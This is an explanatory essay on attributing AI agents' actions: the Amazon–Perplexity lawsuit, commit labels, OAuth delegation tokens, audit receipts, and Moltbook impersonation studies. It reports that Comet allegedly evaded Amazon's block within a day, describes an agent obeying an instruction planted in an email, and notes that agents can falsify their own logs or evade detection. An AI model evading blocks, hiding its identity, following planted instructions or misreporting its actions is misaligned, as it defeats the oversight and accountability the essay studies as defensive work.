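A shop that wants to keep agents out has the opposite problem, because a label makes an agent easier to block. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the resulting lawsuit by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser sends all the requests to Amazon. Amazon is therefore in much the same position as the cloud provider that received Alice's deletion.

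Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the User-Agent string, and limit them to the public parts of the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged Perplexity's assistant, Comet, entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and that Amazon could not distinguish its activity from a human's. Amazon had already objected in its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that Perplexity "persistently refused to operate transparently". According to the complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon also argued that Comet created security risks.

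Perplexity presents the assistant as the customer's tool. It told Insurance Journal (2025) that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier. In a later statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it defended internet users' right to choose whatever AI they want. Perplexity also had a practical reason to refuse the label. Ropes & Gray notes that a distinct User-Agent string would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon is developing its own shopping agents.

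Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' accounts. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August 2026. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

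This decision settles who "accessed" the site under one statute, on one set of facts. The court did not need to decide whether the user or the model chose the product, which an auditor would still want to know. The ruling also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, so a contract could still require agents to be identified. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, who might now face claims themselves.

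Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed some claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

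Amazon can sometimes recognise an agent without a label. On 20 September 2026 it began to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, although Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon must have recognised Muse by some other sign. Such detection can work without the agent's cooperation, but it depends on clues that the agent's maker can change, as Perplexity allegedly did within a day.

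Web Bot Auth would not settle the dispute, because Perplexity objects to being recognised at all. It would also be harder to use in Comet than in a remote browser. OpenAI can keep the signing key for ChatGPT agent on its own servers, but a key built into Comet would be on the customer's computer, where the customer might extract it. Perplexity could instead sign each request remotely, but Comet would then have to report correctly which clicks came from the assistant and which from the customer, since both use the same browser and account.

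### Three kinds of label on a code commit

Programmers also share accounts and tools with their agents. Most software projects record changes with a program called Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit. If Alice's agent fixes a bug in an open-source project, the commit might contain this:

```
Author:     Alice
Committer:  Alice
Message:    Fix the storage cleanup script

            Co-authored-by: Claude
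            Signed-off-by: Alice

Signature:  (made with Alice's key)
```

The author field names the person credited with the change. Git copies the name from Alice's settings, which she or any program running under her account can change. The two lines at the end of the message are trailers, which are also plain text. "Co-authored-by" credits a second contributor, and some projects use "Assisted-by" for AI tools. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code adds a "Co-authored-by" line by default, but users can turn that off or delete the line. Alice could also add Claude's name to a commit she wrote by hand.

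The signature is the only cryptographic part, and it is optional. It covers the author field, the message with its trailers, a hash of the files' state, and the hash of the previous commit. If anyone other than Alice changes the trailer, the signature becomes invalid, but Alice can remove the trailer and sign the new version herself. As with a hash-chained log, other people will notice only if they have kept the old hash.

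GitHub displays a "Verified" badge next to a commit if the signature matches a key registered to the committer's account and the email address belongs to that account. If a developer has configured Git to sign commits automatically, as many do, her AI agent's commits get her signature and badge even if the agent wrote every line. The badge certifies that her registered key signed that exact commit, not that she wrote or read the code. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that users make on its website, so the badge on those commits depends on who was logged in.

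An agent's commits are easier to identify when it has its own account. GitHub's Copilot coding agent appears as the author of its commits and lists the person who gave it the task as a co-author. By default, then, Alice isn't listed as the main author of the agent's work, but she can still ask another model for code and commit it herself.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has long required a "Signed-off-by" trailer from contributors. Despite its name, the trailer is a line of text and involves no cryptography. By adding it, contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, as set out in a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin.

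The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add a "Signed-off-by" trailer, on the grounds that only humans can legally make the certification it represents. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the licence, add their own "Signed-off-by" and take full responsibility. The submission should also include an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and the model version. This trailer can also list specialised analysis tools, but not everyday ones such as a text editor.

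This division is sensible because "Assisted-by" describes who helped compose the code, while "Signed-off-by" identifies the person who answers for it. Even if Alice left out the "Assisted-by" trailer, Bob, the maintainer, would know whom to ask about a faulty change. But he has no technical way to check whether either trailer is true. Contributors mostly send kernel changes by email, and an agent with access to Alice's email could add her "Signed-off-by" as easily as she could. The rule gives maintainers grounds to reject contributors they catch breaking it, and gives honest contributors a standard way to disclose AI help.

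### How often AI-written commits carry a label

To measure how often AI-assisted commits are labelled, researchers must also identify the unlabelled ones, which is hard. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 GitHub commits from 7,393 projects between 2023 and 2025 and looked for signs of eight AI tools. Only 29.5% of the commits explicitly credited the AI. The rate was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for GitHub Copilot. The overall rate rose from almost zero in early 2024 to around 40% in late 2025.

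Software defaults probably explain much of the gap between Claude and Copilot. Claude Code writes its own trailer, whereas a developer who accepts Copilot's suggestions while typing has to add one by hand. If so, the gap reflects this extra work more than any difference in honesty between the two groups of users. The true labelling rate is also probably lower than the measured one, because commits with visible traces of AI were heavily overrepresented in the sample. Kraishan found AI use in 95.2% of the commits, far more than one would expect in a random sample of public code from those years, and a commit with no trace would have had little chance of being counted.

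*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) started from more than 250,000 GitHub projects and searched commit messages, code comments and documentation for statements by developers that they had used generative AI to create content. It found 1,292 such statements in 156 projects, about 0.06% of the total. Voluntary disclosure was therefore rare, but the study gives no labelling rate because nobody knows how many of the other projects used AI without mentioning it.

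Kraishan's rates can illustrate why a missing label is weak evidence that a human wrote a commit. Take 10,000 commits, 3,000 of them written by AI, and suppose that nobody labels human work as AI. If 29.5% of the AI-written commits carry a label, 2,115 do not, and they make up 23% of all unlabelled commits. Finding no label would therefore lower an auditor's estimate of the chance that AI wrote a commit only from 30% to 23%. The estimate would fall to 28% at Copilot's labelling rate of 9.0%, and would still be 8% at Claude's rate of 80.5%.

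These percentages rest on the optimistic assumption that the unlabelled commits are a random selection. A contributor to a project that bans AI code has a reason to delete the trailer, and Perplexity had a reason to keep Comet unrecognisable to Amazon. A crawler has a reason to sign its requests if websites admit it only when they recognise it. Web Bot Auth and commit trailers therefore identify parties willing to be identified, and a signature makes it harder for others to impersonate them. A website or project can encourage labelling by offering labelled agents better access. If it uses labels mainly to turn agents away, fewer agents will label themselves, but the number of agents will not fall.

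## Log entries that name both the user and the agent

Alice's employer issues the credentials her agent needs and can decide what they contain, whereas websites can only encourage visitors to label themselves. The employer could replace the single name in its logs with a delegation record, a credential or log entry that names both the person who gave authority and the agent that acted. The entry for the missing bucket would then show that the agent deleted it on Alice's behalf.

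The storage service has to receive both names from the employer's login system. One way to send them is OAuth, a family of standards that lets users give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password, for example so that a calendar app can read their email.

### Exchanging one token for another

In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens to programs. A token is typically a signed set of claims about who may do what, at which service and until when. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that names only the user, so the service can't tell the two apart. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both.

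Suppose Alice asks her agent to reduce storage costs, and her employer's login system acts as the authorization server:

1. Alice logs in, and the agent's software receives a "subject token" that identifies her.
2. The software also holds an "actor token" that identifies the agent.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorization server and requests access to the storage service.
4. The server checks both tokens. Alice's token can include a "may_act" claim, which identifies a party allowed to act for her, and the server can compare this with the actor token.
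5. The server issues a new token for the storage service, which the agent presents when it asks to delete the bucket.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example",
  "aud":   "https://storage.example",
  "exp":   1796126400,
  "scope": "delete-bucket",
  "sub":   "alice",
  "act":   { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
}
```

The first four lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the permitted action. The "sub" (subject) claim names Alice, who delegated her authority, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent using it.

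If the agent's software sends only Alice's token in step 3, the request contains no actor token, so the result can only be impersonation. Even if the software sends both tokens, the authorization server might not issue a token that names both Alice and the agent. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have logs that list only Alice.

Agents also pass work to other agents. If the cleanup agent hands the deletion to a specialised storage agent, another exchange can produce a token with one "act" claim inside the other:

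```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "storage-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim identifies the current actor, and the innermost identifies the earliest. An auditor can use them to reconstruct the path from Alice to the cleanup agent to the storage agent. However, the storage service may consider only the main claims and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information for the reader, so a service would violate the standard if it refused requests because they had passed through the cleanup agent.

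The "act" claim doesn't indicate whether the actor is an AI. In the standard's first example, the actor is "admin@example.com", which looks like a human administrator, and in the next example the actors are servers. An auditor has to look up "cleanup-agent" in a register to learn what it is.

As with a signing key, a valid token doesn't prove who used it. Many services accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so the log is sure to name the right actor only if the agent alone controlled the token.

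A valid token also doesn't prove that Alice still wants the agent to act. The exchange happens once, and cancelling her original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. Some systems cancel the new token too, but the standard doesn't require it.

### From the token to the log

RFC 8693 specifies tokens, not log entries, so the storage service has to copy both names into its log. A useful entry would include at least this:

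```
time:          2026-12-01 11:58
action:        delete bucket "logs"
on behalf of:  alice
actor:         cleanup-agent
issuer:        login.example
```

If the service copies only the "sub" claim, the entry will again list only Alice, even though the agent's name reached the service.

The OpenID Foundation's paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes the current practice of logging agents' calls as if their users had made them as "a black hole for accountability and forensics". It proposes that agents present tokens naming both the user and the agent at a checkpoint, such as a gateway in front of the company's services. The gateway can then record who authorised each action and which instance of the agent carried it out. It can also exchange the token for a simple API key if an older service accepts nothing else. The older service's log would then show only the key, and an auditor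 would need the gateway's log to find the names.

This approach doesn't cover agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing. They bypass the interfaces where a service would check a delegated token, and according to the OpenID Foundation's paper, their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. The approach also doesn't fully cover shared agents. An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from Alice and Bob, who have different permissions. No widely used protocol supports this, and it isn't obvious whose name should go into the "sub" claim.

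Even if both names are correct, they may not explain the action. Suppose the agent reads an email containing a planted instruction to delete the bucket, and obeys. The log correctly names Alice and her agent, but Alice never asked for the deletion, and the attacker doesn't appear in the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore separates the question of who passed authority to whom from the question of where the information behind an action came from. It recommends that systems check both whenever an agent uses a tool. A delegation record shows only who passed authority to whom.

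### Where the 28% figure comes from

Strata, a company that sells identity software, reports that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace agents' actions to a "human sponsor" across all their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, conducted the survey for Strata, according to *Survey surfaces raft of AI agent identity management challenges*. But in its announcement, which Business Wire carried on 5 February 2026, the alliance says that 28% can trace actions "to a human or system".

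The difference in wording matters because a company that can trace the deletion to a server, but not to Alice, would count towards the 28% in the association's version. If respondents answered that version of the question, the share able to trace actions to a human is at most 28% and could be much lower. The figure also relies on organisations' assessments of their own abilities.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a separate survey, in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. This is closer to the question about Alice's log. The two results are compatible but measure different things, since a company might know that an agent deleted the bucket without knowing whose agent it was.

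### A demonstration on AWS

In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) describes a working system he built for a case like Alice's, in which an agent runs on an engineer's laptop and uses AWS for her. He splits the task into three problems: detecting that an agent caused a request, proving this to the identity provider (the server that vouches for users), and recording it in CloudTrail.

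The first is fairly easy because most agents don't conceal their identity. When a coding agent starts another program, it sets environment variables, named values that the new program can read. The coding agents Claude Code, Amp and OpenAI's Codex each include an identifier for the current session. In Steele's demonstration, a helper program checks for these variables before fetching AWS credentials for the command-line tool. The session identifier can be more useful than the agent's name. If a bucket goes missing, an investigator can use the identifier to look up the conversation and see whether Alice asked for that deletion or only for lower storage costs.

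The second problem is harder because the helper runs on the laptop and the identity provider does not. Normally, the provider would have no reason to believe a message saying that no agent was involved, since an agent could send the same message. Steele uses Apple's App Attest, which became available on Macs with macOS 27 in 2026. It lets the helper send a report that the provider can verify came from an unmodified copy of the helper.

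The helper also keeps two keys in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the Mac's chip. One, which no other app can access, authenticates its connection to the identity provider. It uses the other to encrypt the AWS credentials it stores on disk, so an agent can't read them directly from the file. The encryption is tied to the role AWS issued the credentials for and to the result of the search for an agent, so credentials fetched for Alice herself won't decrypt for a request in which the helper detects her agent.

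For the third problem, the identity provider puts the user, the agent and the session into a signed token. An AWS feature called trusted identity propagation, which the company had recently extended, then carries this information into CloudTrail. Steele published the log entry for a harmless request that asks AWS which identity the caller is using. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
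|---|---|---|
| type | "AssumedRole" | The request used a temporary role |
| onBehalfOf | "aidan", of type "user" | The person for whom the agent acted |
| agent | "amp" | The agent that the helper noticed |
| agent_session | An identifier | The agent's session |
| device_serial | A serial number | The laptop |
| agent_evidence | "env" | The helper relied on environment variables |
| userAgent | "aws-cli/2.42.7" and further details | The client program |

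AWS still has no identity type for agents, and the entry could show the same identity type and client program if Steele had typed the command himself. The identity provider fills in the agent's details in a separate part of the entry. The "agent_evidence" field is a good idea because it lets an auditor see how the helper reached its finding. A company can also base access rules on this information, for example by letting Alice read certain files but refusing the same request from her agent.

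Steele describes the detection as "best-effort". A particularly malicious agent could avoid it, and he did not design the example to prevent that. He considers engineers' laptops only partly trustworthy, and wants to improve day-to-day operations more than to lock the system down. The code is only a demonstration, written entirely by an AI, and Steele has not reviewed it closely.

App Attest doesn't remove this limitation, because it shows only that the helper is genuine, not that the helper can detect every agent. If the genuine helper finds no agent, the provider can trust that it found none, but an agent may still have been there. An entry that names Amp is good evidence in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to falsify the log, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute with Alice, because it ultimately depends on values set by software on her own laptop. Her employer would also have to withdraw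 older credentials, such as the access key in her configuration file, because requests made with that key bypass the helper.

### Who writes the record

In Steele's entry, AWS recorded the request and its time directly but relied on the identity provider for the agent's name. The identity provider relied on the helper, which relied on the agent's own variables.

Figuera (2026) observes in *Notarized Agents* that commercial monitoring products collect their data from inside the agent's software or from the infrastructure of the company running the agent. A compromised or faulty agent can leave out, change or invent entries, because the same software both acts and reports on its actions.

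Figuera proposes that the service receiving a request should sign a receipt for it. In his protocol, Sello, this works as follows:

1. The agent presents a token containing the public encryption key of its owner. The token's issuer has signed this key along with the rest, so the agent can't replace it with another.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
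3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with the service's own key.
4. It sends the receipt to a public log that only allows additions. Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log, which makes later changes detectable.
5. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The agent can't forge or alter these receipts because it never has the service's signing key. The receipts need little storage or processing time. Each signed receipt takes up 467 bytes, and on a laptop Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. He used a simulated log, so these times don't include network delays.

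| | Log written by the agent's software | Receipt signed by the service |
|---|---|---|
| Can a compromised agent change or invent entries? | Yes | No |
| Does it cover actions on the laptop itself? | Yes, if the software reports them | No |
| Does it contain the agent's instructions and reasoning? | It can | No |
| Does it reveal that Alice used the agent's token? | Only if the software notices and reports it | No |

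A receipt therefore helps if the agent lies about its actions, but it doesn't help if Alice lies about whether she or the agent acted. Sello identifies the agent by a hash of its token, so the service would write the same kind of receipt if Alice had used the token herself. The original CloudTrail entry, which AWS also wrote independently of the agent, had the same weakness.

Figuera acknowledges other gaps. An agent that acts without calling a participating service produces no receipts, and a service could conspire with the company running the agent to issue false ones. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The biggest practical problem is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services would have to do extra work to help other people's auditors, and he sees no inherent incentive for them to do it.

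*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that every participant keep records. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Her own agent, the booking agency's and the airline's all took part, and to claim a refund she needs to know which one made the mistake.

In this design, the user's software records her request and any approvals, the agent's records cover its actions and the tasks it passes on, and each service records what it received. A common identifier links the records. The sample entry for an action lists an "actor" of type "agent" and an "on_behalf_of" party of type "user", and refers to the instruction that led to the action.

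That reference would help with Alice's log. The two names don't show whether the agent deleted a bucket because she ordered it to or because it chose to save money that way, but a link to her instruction could. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent's account on its own and want independent records from services to back it up. They say their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in all roles conspiring.

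### Standards after IETF 127

RFC 8693 is an established standard, but companies still lack an agreed way to apply it to AI agents. Most proposals to fill this gap are individual drafts, which people submit to the IETF on their own initiative. They are not standards, and each version expires within six months.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is an individual draft from April, and its first version was due to expire on 1 November. It notes that existing specifications use the "act" claim inconsistently across token types and don't define how to classify actors. Kühlewind and Birkholz, whose proposal is also an individual draft, want to use McGuinness's classification to distinguish AI agents from ordinary services and from programs that people operate.

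Services need to be consistent about which field identifies the user and which identifies the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample token puts the agent in the "sub" claim and lists the user in a separate chain, whereas RFC 8693 puts the user in "sub" and the agent in "act". Kühlewind and Birkholz say their field names are placeholders, but if real services differed in this way, an auditor who always read "sub" as the human would misattribute some actions.

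Other individual drafts deal with longer chains. RFC 8693 doesn't define how to preserve and validate a chain of actors over several exchanges, according to one draft submitted to the IETF, which proposes six formats that balance accountability and privacy differently. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (August 2026) addresses agents that call services at other companies. Each agent in a chain should have no more authority than the one before it. In current systems, often only the issuer's policy enforces this limit, and an outside company can't verify it from the token.

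Progress on a common audit format has been slow. In May 2026, Kühlewind proposed an IETF session on new work to trace what agents do and for whom. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, including the OAuth group. The document history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) shows that the request's status changed to "Declined" on 6 July.

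Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the session took place at the IETF's next November meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which is held to explore whether a subject merits further work and doesn't turn a draft into a standard.

At the same meeting, the OAuth group and a group working on software identity discussed what an identifier in OAuth refers to. It can mean a program in general or one running copy of it, and specifications have not always been clear about the difference. If a thousand employees use the same agent product and a log entry gives only the product's name, an investigator can't tell which copy to examine.

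### The privacy objection

More detailed records also reveal more about the people who use agents. Flanagan describes a user who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and lets her attend a job interview without her employer finding out. An airline needs only part of this information to sell her a ticket. But if the services involved share her instructions, or use identifiers that others can link, someone may be able to reconstruct all of it. Flanagan accepts that identifying agents can help establish liability, but doubts that every party needs to know which person is behind an agent.

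Kühlewind and Birkholz recognise that the identifier their design uses to connect an agent's records also lets services connect the user's activities. To reduce this risk, they suggest using different identifiers for different services, or encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it. They also want public logs to be able to hold a hash of a conversation instead of its text, though the entry would still reveal that an interaction took place and when.

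Jones and colleagues advise issuers to put only necessary data into tokens, and in some cases to replace the user's name with a pseudonym. The OpenID Foundation's paper discusses cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show that it is allowed to access medical records, for example, without revealing its identity. According to the paper, such proofs remain difficult to combine with existing identity standards and legal requirements.

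The objection is weaker inside Alice's company, since her employer already knows who she is. But her session identifier can lead an investigator to everything she typed in that conversation, including things unrelated to the bucket.

A Chinese system ties each agent to a verified person without revealing that person to the services the agent uses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described the system before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so the paper reports no results from actual use. Two of its authors work for state bodies that help run the system.

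The system splits the information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not which agent belongs to them. The State Information Center can link the agent to a pseudonym but doesn't know who is behind it. To identify the person, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to hand over their part. He et al. acknowledge that this protection is institutional, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both can identify anyone in the system. They also note that the registered person might be a front for whoever is responsible.

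The system can trace only actions that leave a signed record. Services that need accountability require a signed proof of the agent's identity with every call, but other services may accept calls without one. He and colleagues concede that less detailed recording protects privacy but leaves gaps in attribution. If an agent causes harm through an unsigned call, the agencies have no record that ties the call to an agent, so they can't use their information about its owner.

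## Keeping humans away from an agent's key

With her agent's key or token, Alice can delete a bucket herself and blame the agent. A log that names agents makes her lie more convincing. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, showed how easy it is to pose as an agent when the people who run agents also hold their keys.

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent at intervals to read new posts and choose whether to write something. To publish a post, the agent's software sends Moltbook a web request containing the agent's API key, a title and the text. The agent's owner can also read the key and use it to send the same kind of request from a terminal, with text she wrote herself.

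The cloud-security company Wiz found a worse problem on 31 January. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a configuration error let anyone on the internet read and change the site's database, which contained about 1.5 million API keys. A stranger could post as any agent with a stolen key, or rewrite existing posts without one. Moltbook closed the gaps a little over three hours after Wiz's first message.

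The repair kept strangers out, but an agent's owner could still use its key. Wiz noted that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz made the same point about individual posts (Fortune, 2026). Owners are harder for an auditor to deal with than strangers because they have a legitimate reason to hold the key.

Wiz also counted about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner, and described the site as largely humans operating fleets of bots. That ratio is weak evidence about who wrote the posts, because only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had ever posted as of 2 February, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

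By one early estimate, humans had probably written about two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts on Moltbook. Its author was looking for signs that agents seek power, and also published a script for posting on the site without running an agent. Humans had probably written 54 of the 93 posts that seemed to express a wish for power. The human share may be much lower on the rest of the site, because the estimate covers only posts with many votes, and people who want attention have a reason to write such posts themselves. The estimate also depends on guesses about authorship that nobody could check.

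### Posting times as evidence

Moltbook kept no record of which posts came from people, so researchers looked for traces of them, mainly in the timing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, starts from OpenClaw's schedule. An agent that wakes every four hours should post at fairly even intervals, while a person posts whenever it suits her. For each author, Li takes the intervals between successive posts and computes their coefficient of variation:

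CoV = s / m,

where m is the mean interval and s is the standard deviation, which measures how far the intervals typically are from the mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours have a mean of 4 and a CoV of 0.16. Intervals of 0.5, 9, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours have a mean of 5 and a CoV of 1.11. Li reads a value below 0.5 as a sign that the agent runs by itself, and a value above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

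The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li could classify only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts.

| CoV | Li's reading | Agents | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The 54.8% is a majority of the frequent posters, but only 9.6% of all the agents in the data.

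An agent that nobody is steering can easily score above 0.5. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that uses half its opportunities to post scores 0.71, which Li counts as unclear. To score below 0.5, it has to use more than three quarters of them.

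A single interruption has a larger effect. If an agent has 20 intervals of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 hours, during which the site was down, its mean interval is 5.9 hours, its standard deviation is 8.5 hours and its CoV is 1.44. A program that was perfectly regular apart from the outage would therefore count as human-influenced. Li reports an outage of that length in early February, and describes a filter for intervals under one second but no correction for the outage.

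The posting rates don't fit the assumed schedule well either. Li gives four hours as the minimum time between an agent's visits to Moltbook, which allows at most six visits a day. Yet the agents classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day. They might have posted more than once per visit, but then the intervals between posts would have been uneven.

In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of agents on Moltbook, Lewis (2026) argues that even intervals between actions can prove automation, but uneven ones can't prove that a human was acting: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An agent's timing may be uneven because another agent mentioned it, a request failed and it retried, or its owner shut the laptop.

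Lewis looks instead for comments that follow each other too quickly for a person to have typed them. An agent called eudaemon_0 posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between them were under a second. Two comments, each more than 700 characters long, arrived less than a millisecond apart. Li's method couldn't detect this pattern because it ignores comments and discards intervals that short.

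Such gaps show that a program sent the comments. Lewis argues that they also rule out a human puppeteer, but a person could write two comments in advance and have a script send both. It is hard to believe anyone did this for 6,224 comments, but an auditor who has to explain one particular comment can't exclude it.

### The restart as a test

Li relies mainly on the outage to validate the method. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to log their agents in again. Li reasons that accounts with an attentive human behind them would return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

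But Li also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to these agents resuming before their human operators returned. The two figures cover different periods and could both be correct, but the explanations contradict each other. The reset also affected regular agents, whose owners had to notice the problem and log them in. The outage is a weak test of the method if either order of return can count as support for it.

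Even the details of the outage are uncertain. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. Another passage suggests that it started a day later, which would fix the arithmetic. With either start time, Moltbook should have been offline for all of 2 February, yet Li counts 101 comments that day from just four accounts, and Lewis quotes a post from the same day. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

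The paper's best-known conclusion is that no clearly autonomous agent started any of six themes from the posts that made headlines, such as claims of consciousness, a mock religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity. Li traced each theme to the first author who raised it, but only four of these authors had a usable timing score. Four authors picked at random from the 9,838 would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The result is therefore compatible with human authorship but adds little evidence for it.

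### A second set of flags

Luo and colleagues had a different reason to look for humans posting as agents. They compared the posts of 10,659 agents with what their owners had written on X, and found a resemblance on 37 of 43 measures, such as topics and punctuation. Owners writing some of the agents' posts themselves could have caused this resemblance, so the researchers repeated the analysis without suspicious accounts.

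One test flagged 942 agents (8.8%) that met at least three of four criteria, such as rarely posting at night. Another flagged the 2,142 agents (20.1%) with a coefficient of variation above 1.0. Most of the resemblance remained after both exclusions.

The second test uses the same threshold as Li, but 20.1% and 54.8% are shares of different groups. Luo and colleagues divide by all the agents in their sample, half of which had posted at most twice. Two posts give only one interval, so there is no variation to measure. Their data also end after the first week. A more serious problem for an auditor is that the two tests in the same study flag very different numbers of agents, and the data don't show which is more accurate.

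They also point out that posts were spread almost evenly over the 24 hours, as one would expect from programs that run around the clock. But owners in many time zones who typed every post by hand and slept at night would also produce a fairly even spread.

Neither study has ground truth, a set of posts whose origin is known. Without it, a researcher can count how many accounts a rule flags but not how many it flags correctly. Luo and colleagues call the true boundary between autonomous and human-controlled accounts unobservable. Li suggests experiments in which researchers know which agents a human is prompting. Researchers would still have to decide whether a post counts as human when the owner picks the subject and the model writes the text.

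The resemblance between agents and their owners is weak, with a typical correlation of about 0.07, but it suggests that agents pick up some of their owners' habits. Alice's favourite expressions in a message would therefore be poor evidence that she, rather than her agent, wrote it.

### Challenges that only a machine can answer in time

A site could also test visitors before accepting a post. A CAPTCHA is a task that is easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters. Several projects have reversed the idea, using tasks that no person could do fast enough.

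BOTCHA is a guestbook meant only for autonomous agents, and explicitly not for "humans using AI". It works as follows:

1. The site sends a block of random-looking data and a list of instructions in English, for example to flip every bit in bytes 78 to 98.
2. The agent works out what the instructions mean, ignores any decoys among them, and writes a short program to carry out the rest.
3. It hashes the results and returns the answer within 30 seconds.
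4. The site issues a token, with which the agent can post a message.

The two entries on display took about 11 and 12 seconds. Nobody could do these calculations by hand in that time, but a person can have an agent do them. The site supplies instructions for signing the guestbook that a visitor can paste into "any AI agent", and she can add the words she wants it to leave there.

The problem is not specific to this puzzle. If T(agent) is the set of tasks that an agent can complete within the time limit, and T(person + agent) is the set that a person with the same agent can complete, then apart from a small delay for passing the task on,

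T(agent) ⊆ T(person + agent).

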